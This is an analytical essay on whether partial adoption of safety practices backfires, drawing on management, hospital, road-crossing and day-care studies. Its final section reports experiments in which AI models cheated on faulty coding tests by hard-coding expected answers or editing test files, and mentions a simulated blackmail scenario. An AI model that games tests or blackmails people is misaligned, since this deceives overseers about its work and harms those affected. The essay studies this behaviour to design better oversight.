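Ennen and Richter searched 80 leading journals from 1988 to 2008 for empirical work on complementarities in organizations and found 73 studies. None was an experiment, nearly all compared firms at one point in time, and only one followed a firm through a long process of change. The lack of long-term evidence makes partial adoption hard to judge, because performance may dip before it recovers, as it has for some manufacturers adopting AI.

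The results differed sharply by method. Forty-four studies tested interactions between a few named practices, such as training and profit sharing. Of these, 19 found complements throughout, 20 had mixed results, and 5 found no complements. The other 29 studies compared whole systems of practices, and 24 of them found complements throughout (the review also gives this number as 23).

Interaction studies and systems studies still reach different results when they examine similar practices. Ennen and Richter compared three interaction studies of personnel practices with three systems studies of much the same practices. The interaction studies together tested 18 pairs of practices and found only three to be complements. The systems studies, including the steel study, all favoured the full bundle.

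Ennen and Richter think that complementarities belong to whole systems and may appear only when most of the elements are in place. This is possible, and in the four-practice formula it would put the effect in the last term. But a systems study could easily mistake simple addition for complementarity. If each of four practices adds 1 to performance regardless of the others, a firm with all four will outperform a firm with none by 4. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what each practice adds alone, and systems studies often provide little evidence about that.

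The best-known meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, has the same limitation. In 2006, James Combs and colleagues combined 92 studies of high-performance work practices, the usual name for practices like those in the steel mills. They estimated an overall correlation of 0.20 between the practices and organizational performance, which means that the practices account for about 4% of the variation in performance. The correlation was stronger for systems of practices than for individual practices.

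Even without complements, a system of practices should correlate more strongly with performance than a single practice does. If four practices are uncorrelated with one another, each has a correlation of 0.1 with performance, and their effects add up, an index that counts them will have a correlation of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, twice that of any one practice. If firms tend to adopt the practices together, the advantage of the index is smaller, but it usually doesn't disappear.

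*A Systematic Review of Human Resource Systems* (Boon et al., 2019) reports that researchers now tend to agree on studying systems of practices, but still need clearer ways to measure the practices and combine them. It is hard to tell whether a bundle is complete if every study uses a different list of practices.

*Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) tested directly for a three-way interaction between software for managing staff, performance pay and the analysis of personnel data. It followed 189 firms that had bought the software or might have bought it. The software was associated with a large productivity premium in firms that had both of the other practices, and with a smaller benefit, not a loss, in firms that adopted it alone. All three together did better than the pairs would suggest. Buying this software is probably the closest match in the management literature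 to buying a monitoring tool, since somebody has to analyse and act on the information it supplies.

Some evidence does suggest a loss in net value. *Do “High Performance” Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?* (Cappelli and Neumark, 1999) used Census Bureau survey data on American employers. According to Shaw's summary of the results, the practices raised labour costs per worker, and there was no clear evidence that firms benefited. A firm that pays more and gets no more output would have been better off financially without the practices. But this finding is about the practices in general, so it doesn't show that partial adoption caused any loss.

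### Deadly combinations

The closest idea in this literature to harmful partial adoption is the "deadly combination". Brian Becker, Mark Huselid and their co-authors used the phrase in 1997 for personnel practices that make sense separately but undermine each other. A firm might organize its staff into teams but base raises on individual results, so that anyone who helps a colleague loses money. Or it might run an elaborate appraisal system but pay strong and weak performers almost the same. These examples are plausible, but they are only illustrations, with no estimates of how much the firms lost.

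Combining teams with individual raises can be seen either as pairing two practices that clash, which would make them substitutes, or as leaving a reform half finished. The old system had individual work and individual pay, and the new one has teamwork and team pay. A firm that changes the work but not the pay may do worse than under either system, because the old pay scheme still rewards individual performance instead of teamwork.

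An AI firm could have a similar problem if it added an alert system but left its engineers' targets unchanged. An engineer whose bonus depends on shipping features has a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. Real firms that lack a practice usually have some older habit or incentive in its place, which can help or hurt.

Ichniowski and Shaw describe a study by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul that measured one such clash among 142 pickers on a fruit farm over 108 days. At first the farm paid pickers according to how much they picked relative to the others, so a fast worker lowered everyone else's pay. People who worked alongside their friends held back. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per unit of fruit, average productivity rose by 58%, and those who had been working with friends improved the most. Relative pay was therefore a poor fit for groups of friends. But the study compared it only with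 the fixed rate, so it doesn't show how either incentive scheme would compare with an hourly wage.

### Why firms' own choices are hard to learn from

Researchers have two main ways to look for complements in data on firms. One, the adoption test, looks at which practices firms adopt together. If two practices are worth more in combination, sensible managers will tend to choose both or neither, so the practices should be positively correlated across firms. The steel lines pass this test, since Ichniowski and Shaw found many significant positive correlations between practices.

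The performance test instead compares the results of firms with neither practice, one of them, or both, and checks whether the inequality for complements holds. Researchers usually fit an equation that predicts performance from each practice and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product suggests that the practices are complements.

Factors the researcher can't observe can bias each test. A capable manager may introduce good training and good incentive pay for separate reasons, or a consultant may sell both to the same client. The practices will then be correlated even if neither makes the other more valuable. Researchers can address this by finding something that makes the first practice cheaper without directly affecting the second, such as a training subsidy, and checking whether firms that receive it also adopt the second more often. Ashish Arora discussed tests of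 this general type in a 1996 note in *Economics Letters*.

The performance test has a similar weakness. Suppose two practices each add 2 to any firm's output and don't interact. Well-run firms produce 10 without either practice, and ordinary firms produce 6. If the well-run firms adopt both practices and the ordinary firms adopt one or none, average output will be 6 with neither practice, 8 with either one alone and 14 with both. Since 14 + 6 is more than 8 + 8, the practices look like strong complements, but only because the firms that adopted both were more productive to begin with.

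The bias can also go the other way. If the well-run firms each adopted one practice and the ordinary firms adopted both or neither, the averages would be 6 for firms with neither practice, 12 for firms with either one alone, and 10 for firms with both. The practices would then look like substitutes, even though each still adds the same amount whether or not a firm has the other.

Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each practice is more valuable to some firms than to others for reasons the researcher can't observe. The direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and whether the firms that gain more than most from one also gain more than most from the other. Several common methods can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between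 them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Their solution is to estimate how the practices affect output together with why each firm adopted them. This requires an outside influence on adoption that is independent of the hidden gains, which is hard to find. For AI oversight, one might be a rule that forced some firms to keep logs for reasons unrelated to how risky their agents were.

The steel researchers relied on close knowledge of the plants instead. They chose nearly identical lines, toured them, and asked managers why they had or hadn't changed. Aral and colleagues used timing, and found that productivity rose when the software went live, not when the firm bought it, which could be years earlier. If successful firms had just been more inclined to buy software, there would be no obvious reason for productivity to rise only once it was in use. This is good evidence against reverse causation,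 although a firm might improve other things at the same time.

### Why interactions need large samples

Even a perfect experiment would need many more observations to measure an interaction than to measure the effect of one practice. Suppose N participants are split evenly between neither practice, the first alone, the second alone and both, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ in each group. To estimate the average effect of the first practice, the experimenter compares the half who have it with the half who don't. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

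2σ / √N

The interaction is the result for both, plus the result for neither, minus the results for each alone. It combines four groups, each with only a quarter of the participants, and its standard error is

4σ / √N

Chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an experiment needs four times as many participants to measure the interaction as precisely as the single effect. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, the experiment needs sixteen times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting it. The table assumes an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% significance level.

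| Effect to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of one practice, 0.2 standard deviations | About 800 |
| Interaction of the same size | About 3,100 |
| Interaction half that size | About 12,500 |

An experiment with four practices has sixteen groups, and each of the 24 inequalities compares only four of them. Testing even one inequality for an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore take about 12,500 participants in total.

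A study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one practice has only a 29% chance of detecting an equally large interaction, and about an 11% chance if the interaction is half as large. This may explain some of the mixed results Ennen and Richter found. When a survey of a few hundred firms finds no significant interaction between training and profit sharing, the practices may not interact, or the survey may be too small to detect an interaction. The steel study had 2,190 observations, but its effective sample was much smaller because they came from only 36 lines, and a line that ran well one month tended to run well the next.

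### A randomized test in Tanzania

Firms rarely let researchers assign their practices at random, but schools sometimes do. Isaac Mbiti, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues ran an experiment in 350 Tanzanian schools, published in 2019 as *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*. They gave 70 schools a grant to spend as they saw fit, offered teachers in another 70 a bonus based on their pupils' test results, and gave a further 70 both. The remaining 140 schools received neither. Random assignment made it unlikely that well-run schools would be concentrated in the group that received both.

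After two years, the grants alone had not improved test scores. The bonuses alone had some positive effect, though the evidence for it was weaker. In schools that received both, scores rose significantly, and by significantly more than the sum of the two separate effects. This result satisfies the inequality for complements, which the experiment was designed to test.

The experiment also gives a fairly clean example of partial adoption that was worse than none in cost but not in learning. Judged by test scores, a grant without bonuses had negative net value because it cost money and achieved nothing, but it didn't make pupils learn less. Bonuses alone may well have been worth having, so one form of partial adoption was a bad choice and the other was possibly a good one. A grant is a little like a log of an AI system's actions, in that it gives people something to work with but no particular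 reason to use it.

Teaching is very different from supervising software agents, and the two treatments were money and bonuses, not steps in a safety process. Still, the result is stronger evidence for complements than any number of surveys comparing firms with full bundles to firms with none. It also shows that a big enough study can detect a large interaction if it includes each practice on its own.

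### What carries over to oversight

The management studies offer some support for treating the six pairs of oversight practices differently. Ennen and Richter found that resources were more likely to be complements when they were unlike each other, and that adding more of the same kind often brought diminishing returns. This fits the view that monitoring and escalation, which do different jobs, are more likely to be complements than two checks on the same command.

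Steel production differs from AI oversight mainly in the outcome measured. A steel line either runs or stops, so every hour adds to the data. Most agent sessions end without serious harm whatever oversight the firm has, so their results provide very little evidence about which practices work. Hospital bundles for preventing infection are a closer comparison, because most patients would not have been infected even without them.

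Suppose one agent session in 1,000 causes harm, and that monitoring and escalation halve that rate when used together but have no effect alone. An experimenter would need about 47,000 sessions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between using neither practice and using both. Confirming that the gain comes from the combination would require four groups (neither practice, each one alone, and both), with about 110,000 sessions in each. A large AI company could collect those 440,000 sessions fairly easily, but a firm like PocketOS could not, and it would learn almost nothing from comparing its incidents before and after buying a tool.

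Oversight also affects which incidents a firm detects. A steel mill can measure its uptime with or without problem-solving teams, but a firm without logs may never discover that an agent copied customer data or used the wrong password. In a survey, firms with logging alone could therefore easily report more harm than firms with no oversight, even if logging had prevented some. Anyone who took those figures at face value would conclude that partial adoption was worse than none.

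The timing of adoption could create the same illusion. Firms often tighten oversight after something goes wrong, or because they are about to give agents more dangerous work, so the firms with some oversight would include many of those at the highest risk. The go-live method could help if researchers compared incidents in the months before a firm bought a monitoring tool, between purchase and activation, and after activation. They would still need a measure of harm that didn't depend on the tool.

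The studies also provide little evidence about false assurance. A steel mill that introduces team meetings has no obvious reason to run its line more dangerously, so partial bundles there were unlikely to increase harm by encouraging risk. Oversight of AI agents can encourage riskier use, so the lack of harmful partial bundles in steel is weak evidence that firms using AI agents will have none.

Planted tests avoid some of these difficulties. In its study of permission prompts, Anthropic planted the dangerous commands, so it knew how many there were and didn't have to wait for real ones. An experimenter could test different combinations of practices the same way and get a usable answer from a few thousand sessions. But people may treat a planted danger differently from a real one, and a short test can't show whether a firm would take more risks over the following year because it trusted the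 result.

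## Have half-adopted safety measures backfired in other fields?

Some half-adopted measures have backfired. On busy American roads, drivers hit pedestrians more often at painted crossings without signals than at unpainted ones nearby. A small fine for collecting children late from Israeli day-care centres roughly doubled the number of late parents. Other half-adopted measures seem to have had no effect, such as rules for preventing infections in American hospitals that didn't make sure staff followed them.

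These cases are analogies for AI oversight rather than tests of it, but they are more useful than the steel mills for judging whether partial adoption can increase harm.

### Infection rules in intensive care

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, promoted a bundle of five precautions for staff: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers during insertion, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin, and check every day whether the patient still needs the line.

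In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* (2011), Furuya, Dick and colleagues surveyed infection-control managers at 250 American hospitals and compared their answers with the units' reported infection rates. Of 415 units, 204 had a written policy on the central line bundle. Only 91 of those monitored whether staff followed it, and only 35 reported that staff followed all of it at least 95% of the time.

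Neither a written policy nor monitoring with compliance below 95% was associated with fewer infections. But units with at least 95% compliance on any one of three precautions (barriers, choice of vein and the daily check) had about one fewer infection per 1,000 line days. A line day is one patient with a line for one day. For an average unit that had followed none of the three, the model implies a fall from 2.72 infections to 1.69, or 38%. At the article's figure of $18,000 per infection, that would save about $18,500 per 1,000 line days.

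These results suggest that the management steps depend on one another. A policy sets out what staff should do, monitoring shows whether they do it, and managers then have to act on what they learn. These steps prevent infections only if doctors then take precautions such as putting up sterile drapes. The clinical precautions seem to depend less on one another. Drapes keep bacteria away from the insertion site, and the daily check shortens the time the line stays in, so each can help without the other.

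The evidence for the chain has a gap because the survey covered compliance only in units that monitored it. It couldn't identify units whose staff were careful without any policy or monitoring, and the test for complements needs those units. If they had equally few infections, policies and monitoring would be useful only for getting staff to comply, and a unit that already complied wouldn't need them.

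The evidence on the clinical precautions is also weaker than it looks. Units that followed the whole bundle had 0.32 fewer infections per 1,000 line days than other units, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.17 fewer to 1.54 more. Since the average rate was only 2.1, the full bundle could have prevented nearly all infections or none. The comparison group also included units that did one or two of the precautions well. So the study found no clear extra gain from the full bundle, but it could easily have missed a large one.

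A later, larger survey by Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2016), *Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infection Reduction and Bundle Compliance in Intensive Care Units*, covered 984 units in 632 hospitals. Excellent compliance with just one precaution was associated with 23% fewer infections, compared with 33% fewer for all five. Again, a written policy alone made no detectable difference, and neither did compliance below 75%.

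By those figures, one precaution gives about 70% of the benefit of the full bundle. If each of the five precautions cut infections by 23% independently of the others, all five would cut them by 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73%. The observed reduction for the full bundle is less than half of that, which fits substitutes much better than complements. But the confidence intervals for one precaution and for all five overlap, and units that follow one precaution very well may be careful in other ways that the survey didn't measure.

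Both surveys look at hospitals at one point in time and rely on self-reported data. In the 2011 survey, 57% of eligible hospitals responded, and the researchers counted missing compliance figures as low. They also checked whether hospitals were exaggerating their performance. If some were, those claiming high compliance should also have reported less pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which the bundle doesn't target, but they didn't. This result also counts somewhat against the idea that good units simply had fewer infections of every kind.

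Precautions may still reduce infections when compliance is below 95%. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) describes a Chilean unit that introduced one set of precautions for inserting central lines and another for maintaining them. Staff followed the maintenance set only 62.9% of the time, but infections fell from 10 in the first half of 2015 to 4 in the first half of 2016. This is weak evidence, because the unit started the programme after an unusual rise in infections, which might have subsided anyway. The numbers are also very small. If the underlying rate had been the same in both periods, there would still have been about a 12% chance that at least 10 of the 14 infections occurred in the 2015 period.

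A written policy that nobody enforces is therefore best classed as having no benefit. It is also slightly worse in net value than no policy, because someone has to write it and perhaps collect compliance figures that change nothing. Neither survey suggests that it increases harm. Much the same is probably true if an AI firm requires engineers to answer every alert within an hour but never checks whether they do.

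### Painted crossings on busy roads

Most American jurisdictions allow pedestrians to cross at any intersection, with or without a painted crosswalk. Paint makes the crossing more visible but does nothing by itself to stop cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005), by Charles Zegeer and colleagues, tested whether the paint helps where there is no traffic signal or stop sign.

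The researchers matched 1,000 painted crossings in 30 American cities and counties with 1,000 unpainted ones, usually on the opposite side of the same intersection. They counted pedestrians at both sites in each pair at the same time, and used about five years of police records. Drivers hit 229 pedestrians at the 2,000 sites, or about one crash per site every 44 years. The table shows crashes per million pedestrian crossings. A raised median is an island in the middle of the road where people can wait.

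| Type of road | Painted | Unpainted |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three or more lanes, no raised median, under 12,000 vehicles a day | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Three or more lanes, no raised median, 12,000 to 15,000 vehicles | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Three or more lanes, no raised median, over 15,000 vehicles | 1.37 | 0.28 |
| Three or more lanes, raised median, under 15,000 vehicles | 0.17 | 0 |
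| Three or more lanes, raised median, over 15,000 vehicles | 0.74 | 0.17 |

On two-lane roads and quieter multi-lane roads, paint made no significant difference to crashes. On multi-lane roads without a raised median, painted crossings had significantly more crashes than unpainted ones once traffic passed about 12,000 vehicles a day. With a raised median, the threshold was about 15,000. Above these levels, the crash rate at painted crossings was more than four times the rate at unpainted ones.

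The exact ratio is uncertain because few crashes happened at unpainted crossings, with only eight in the two busiest groups without a raised median. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. On the busiest roads without a median, painted crossings had 75% of the pedestrians and 94% of the crashes. Paint attracting more people can't explain the pattern either, since the rates already account for how many people cross.

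The usual explanation is risk compensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. In an often-cited 1972 study of San Diego, Herms found more crashes at painted crossings and blamed incautious pedestrians, but according to the Federal Highway Administration, the study included no data on how pedestrians behaved. Knoblauch and colleagues later watched people before and after cities painted crossings at 11 sites, all on roads with two or three lanes. Pedestrians were no less vigilant afterwards, and looked around slightly more before stepping out. Drivers slowed by about one mile an hour. This is fairly good evidence against risk compensation on small roads, but nobody had done a similar study on the wider roads where most of the extra crashes occurred.

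Risk compensation could also make a dangerous road safer than expected. The crossings study found no link between speed limits and how often crashes happened, and one suggested reason is that people avoid crossing in short gaps when traffic is fast. But 93% of the sites had limits between 25 and 35 miles an hour, so the study had little chance of finding a link.

The crash reports suggest a more specific mechanism. On a road with at least two lanes in the same direction, one driver stops for a pedestrian, and the stopped car hides the pedestrian from a driver coming up in the next lane. Crashes of this kind made up 33 of the 188 at painted crossings and none of the 41 at unpainted ones. If paint makes some drivers stop but not others, it could create this danger even when pedestrians are as careful as before. But this mechanism can't explain all of the extra risk at painted crossings, because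 without those 33 crashes, painted crossings would still have 79% of the remaining crashes and only 67% of the pedestrians.

Age also explains some of the difference. On roads with four or more lanes, 81% of pedestrians aged 65 or over used the painted crossing of each pair, and older people are at much greater risk. Paint may draw them away from a safer crossing at the nearest traffic light. But they were only 18% of those hit at painted crossings on multi-lane roads, so leaving them out would lower the crash rate there by less than a fifth, which is small compared with a fourfold difference.

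Finally, cities may paint crossings where crossing is already dangerous. San Diego's rules in the 1960s favoured sites with few gaps in traffic, many pedestrians and a record of crashes. Comparing painted and unpainted crossings on the same street removes much of this bias, but the painted one may still lead to a bus stop or a bar. Painting crossings at random would settle the question, but the researchers ruled that out because cities would worry about liability.

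An older study, reported by Los Angeles County in 1967, compared the same 89 intersections before and after the county painted crossings there. Crashes involving pedestrians rose from 4 to 15, and every site with an increase had more than 10,900 vehicles a day, close to the threshold in the later study. Rear-end collisions rose from 31 to 58, which would fit with more drivers stopping suddenly. The county had no comparison group and didn't count pedestrians, so some of the increase could reflect more people crossing. But the two studies have different weaknesses and both found the problem on busy roads, which makes it more likely that the paint itself did some harm.

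The table also allows a rough check on whether paint and raised medians are complements. On roads with more than 15,000 vehicles a day, the crash rate is 0.28 with neither, 1.37 with paint alone, 0.17 with a median alone and 0.74 with both. Because lower rates are better, the two are complements if the rates for both and neither add up to less than the rates for each alone. The sums are 1.02 and 1.54, so they meet this test. But the crash rate is still higher with both than with neither. Adding a complement can therefore undo some of the harm from a bad half-measure and still leave people worse off than doing nothing.

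That calculation is weak evidence about roads, because it depends on nine crashes at unpainted crossings and cities don't place medians at random. The result also depends on how one measures the effect. In proportional terms, a median is associated with 46% fewer crashes at painted crossings and 39% fewer at unpainted ones, which is close to no interaction.

Adding stronger measures may help more. In Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, a researcher added signs, then a stop line, then amber lights that pedestrians could switch on. The share of drivers who gave way rose from about 25% to 40% at one intersection and from 35% to 45% at another. The crossings study left out every site with a traffic signal, so it can't show how well paint works as part of a full set of safety measures. Its guidelines recommended against paint alone on roads with four or more lanes and traffic above the two thresholds, and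 suggested adding measures such as signals or traffic calming. They also warned cities not to use the results as an excuse for doing nothing.

Paint alone had no safety benefit on quiet roads, and it was slightly worse overall than no paint if safety was the only aim. On busy multi-lane roads, it probably caused more harm than no paint. A city might still value a painted crossing because it helps people get across the road.

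### A fine that was too small

The day-care study has the strongest design of the three, because the researchers chose at random which centres would introduce a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six of the centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without giving parents a reason. The other four never had a fine.

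| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres with the fine, and by more at each of them than at any of the four without it. If the fine had no effect, choosing the six centres at random would produce that pattern one time in 210. Ten centres is a small sample, and the researchers dropped two others because their records were incomplete, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

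One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. Once the centre announced a fine, parents could reasonably conclude that nothing worse would happen. Lateness took a few weeks to rise to its new level, as it would if parents were testing how the centre reacted.

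The other explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Afterwards, they could treat it as a service with a low price compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and both probably apply to some parents.

The fine displaced something that had been limiting lateness, whether that was fear of a worse penalty or a sense of obligation. Neither explanation is risk compensation, because the fine didn't make anyone feel safer. The centres could already detect lateness, since they recorded the names of late parents. In the terms used for AI agents, they had logging and monitoring, and they added a weak response.

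A heavier penalty would probably have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini note, from casual observation only, that many American centres charge a large fee that grows with the delay, and that few parents there seem to be late. They also describe an experiment in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing for correct answers. A small incentive can therefore be worse than none, even if a larger one would help.

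The fine did more harm than having no fine, if harm means keeping teachers after hours. Whether it was also worse in net value depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The fines went to the owner, and the teachers who stayed late got nothing extra, so an owner who looked only at the accounts might have called the policy a success. The fine was a single measure that was too small, not a group of measures with some missing, so this case doesn't test whether measures are complements.

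The last four weeks may matter most for anyone planning a trial of oversight practices, because lateness did not come back down in that time even though the fine had been dropped. A firm that removes one practice at a time from a full set, to see which ones matter, assumes that people will then behave as if the practice had never existed, which the day-care parents did not do. Comparing teams that start with different practices would avoid this problem.

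### What the backfiring cases have in common

The painted crossings and the fine both did little to prevent the dangerous or unwanted act directly. Paint can't stop a car, and a fine of less than three dollars didn't keep parents from whatever was delaying them. With so little harm prevented, the earlier threshold p/(1 − p) was close to zero, so even a small change in behaviour could make the measure worse than none.

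Both measures were also visible to people who could respond to them. Parents read the notice about the fine, and pedestrians and drivers could see the lines on the road. A hospital's infection policy is different, because patients don't choose how bacteria reach their blood and staff who ignore the policy carry on as before. That is probably why it did no detectable harm. An unread log that few people know about is closer to the hospital policy. Telling all of a firm's staff that software monitors every agent is more like painting the crossing, although the comparison doesn't show whether people then use AI more riskily.

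Some informal protection also existed already and could be lost. Parents had been restraining themselves, and some pedestrians had presumably been walking to a traffic light or waiting for every lane to clear. Similarly, an engineer at an AI firm might read an agent's commands out of habit, then stop once there is an alert system. If nobody was checking the commands before, the alert system has less to displace.

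The effect also depended on the level of danger, at least on the roads. The same paint that was associated with four times as many crashes on a busy six-lane road made no difference on a quiet street. A half-measure that looks harmless while agents work only in a test environment could do damage once they have access to live systems, and a pilot in the test environment wouldn't reveal it.

Two cases can't show how often half-adopted safety measures backfire. People remember these cases partly because the results were so surprising, and papers about partial measures that helped a little rarely become famous.

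## What happens when AI agents get one safeguard instead of two?

In the most direct experiment so far, AI agents cheated less with one safeguard than with none, and least with both. The safeguards were mild substitutes, meaning that together they prevented slightly less cheating than the sum of what each prevented alone. One model seemed to cheat more with either safeguard alone than with neither, but the difference was only two or three runs out of 45, which could easily be chance.

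### An experiment with broken tests

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight AI models nine hard programming problems with faulty automatic tests. One problem had many correct answers, but its test accepted only one, which included the date of the contest the problem came from. An agent that solved the problem properly would still fail the test. It could report the fault, give up, or cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the test files. The models almost never cheated on nine other problems with sound tests.

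The experiment tested two safeguards. One was an escalation channel, a tool that let the agent report to human reviewers instead of submitting a fake solution. The other was a written policy in the agent's workspace that listed forbidden kinds of cheating. Each model tried each problem five times in each of four arrangements: neither safeguard, the channel alone, the policy alone, and both. Each arrangement therefore had 45 runs per model and 360 runs in total.

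Only the channel is an oversight practice, since the policy is an instruction that nobody enforces. The channel was incomplete because the tool replied only that the report was in a queue, and no reviewer intervened during the run. The experiment therefore measures how the safeguards change agents' behavior, not whether people would act on the reports.

### Do the gains add up?

| Safeguards | Runs with cheating, out of 360 | Rate | Cheating runs prevented |
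|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | 0 |
| Escalation channel alone | 54 | 15.0% | 31 |
| Written policy alone | 35 | 9.7% | 50 |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% | 66 |

Compared with having neither safeguard, the channel alone prevents 31 cheating runs, the policy alone prevents 50, and both together prevent 66. The safeguards are therefore substitutes if the payoff is the number of cheating runs prevented, because 66 is less than the sum of the separate gains, 81. In percentage points, the separate gains are 8.6 and 13.9, which add up to 22.5, while the joint gain is 18.3. When the policy is already in place, adding the channel prevents only 16 more cheating runs.

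The 4.2-point shortfall has a standard error of about 3.5 if the runs are independent, so the safeguards might have additive effects or even be weak complements. Baseline cheating also ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across the nine problems, so the results for other tasks are less certain than one would expect from 360 runs.

The wording of the prompts could have biased the result in either direction. Agents with only the channel were also told that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests. That is already a small policy, so it would make the two safeguards look more like substitutes. Agents with both safeguards were told that they "must escalate rather than proceed" if the task conflicted with the policy. This instruction was firmer than any given to agents with one safeguard, which would make the safeguards look more like complements.

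Gomez's choice of models probably made the two safeguards look slightly more like substitutes than they are. Gomez kept only models that cheated in at least 4 of 45 runs without safeguards, and used the same runs as the baseline. If a model reached that threshold by chance, its baseline cheating rate would be too high. The excess would count twice when the gains from each safeguard alone are added together, but only once in the gain from using both.

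### Why the answer depends on the scale

Two safeguards can be substitutes when their effects are measured in percentage points and still work independently. The channel alone left 64% of the baseline cheating, and the policy alone left 41%. If each removed the same share when combined, about 26% (0.64 × 0.41) would remain, or 22 runs. The actual figure was 19, so the safeguards worked roughly independently.

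Statisticians often compare odds instead, meaning the number of runs with cheating divided by the number without. The odds were 85/275 with neither safeguard and 54/306 with the channel alone, so the channel divided the odds by 1.75. The policy alone divided them by 2.87. If the effects multiply, both safeguards together should divide the odds by 5.0, and the observed factor was 5.5.

Gomez used a regression that compares runs by the same model on the same problem, which gives larger figures of 2.14 for the channel, 4.10 for the policy and 9.18 for both. The product of the first two is 8.8, so again there is almost no interaction. These estimates are also imprecise, since the raw counts suggest the joint effect on the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about twice the product.

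The results differ between the two scales because the same change in the odds changes the cheating rate by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting rate. The next table applies the regression's figures for the two single safeguards to agents with starting cheating rates of 20% and 90%, assuming that the effects multiply exactly.

| Safeguards | Starting at 20% | Starting at 90% |
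|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Channel alone | 10.5% | 80.8% |
| Policy alone | 5.7% | 68.7% |
| Both | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Sum of the separate gains | 23.8 points | 30.5 points |
| Joint gain | 17.2 points | 39.4 points |

The same safeguards are substitutes for agents that rarely cheat and complements for agents that nearly always do. When an agent starts out cheating 90% of the time, one safeguard lowers the rate only slightly, but enough that the other has more effect. The safeguards change from substitutes to complements at a starting rate of about 75%. Only the most troublesome tasks have rates that high, although one of the nine problems in the experiment started at 77.5%.

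A firm that loses about the same amount each time an agent cheats should measure a safeguard's effect in percentage points, because these reflect how many runs involve cheating. Odds are more useful for guessing how a safeguard would perform where the starting rate of cheating is different. A report that two safeguards "do not interact" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale.

### Models that have already stopped cheating

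Four of the eight models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code) stopped cheating entirely with the policy alone, so adding the channel could not reduce their cheating further. Each safeguard alone prevented all 5 of Fable's baseline cheating runs, and the two together prevented the same 5. Measured in percentage points, that counts as strong evidence that the safeguards are substitutes. These four models account for 8 of the 15 runs by which the joint gain falls short of the sum of the separate gains.

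The same models contribute nothing to the odds-scale estimate of what the channel adds to the policy, because their cheating rate under the policy is zero with or without the channel. The estimate comes from the other four models, where adding the channel cut cheating from 35 runs to 19.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran into the same problem in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, which tested seven models on coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly. When a scripted teammate said it had reported the faulty test, cheating fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, while the odds of cheating fell by 65%. The figures differ so much because two Claude models never cheated and two other models nearly always did. These four contributed almost nothing to the odds estimate but held down the average change in percentage points. Among DeepSeek's agents, cheating fell from 78.3% to 45.0%.

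In an earlier study by Gomez, a second safeguard had even less harm left to prevent. In a simulated scenario where ten models could commit blackmail, an escalation channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. With the channel in place, a second safeguard could prevent at most 1.21 percentage points of harm, so any safeguard that would prevent more than that by itself is a substitute for the channel. The channel removed 97% of the harm in this scenario but only 36% of the cheating in the coding experiment, so a firm can't assume that a channel that works well alone on one task will do so on another.

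### Was one safeguard ever worse than none?

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the only model that did worse with either safeguard alone. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with the channel alone.

| Runs with cheating, out of 45 | Neither | Channel alone | Policy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 (24.4%) | 13 (28.9%) | 14 (31.1%) | 8 (17.8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 (15.6%) | 8 (17.8%) | 0 | 0 |

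Chance could explain Flash's figures, although they have the pattern that would make partial adoption a mistake. If the policy made no difference to Flash, a gap of three runs or more would still occur about 64% of the time, and a gap of two or more, as seen with the channel, about 81% of the time. Luna's two arrangements had 15 cheating runs in total, an odd number, so its gap of one run is the smallest possible.

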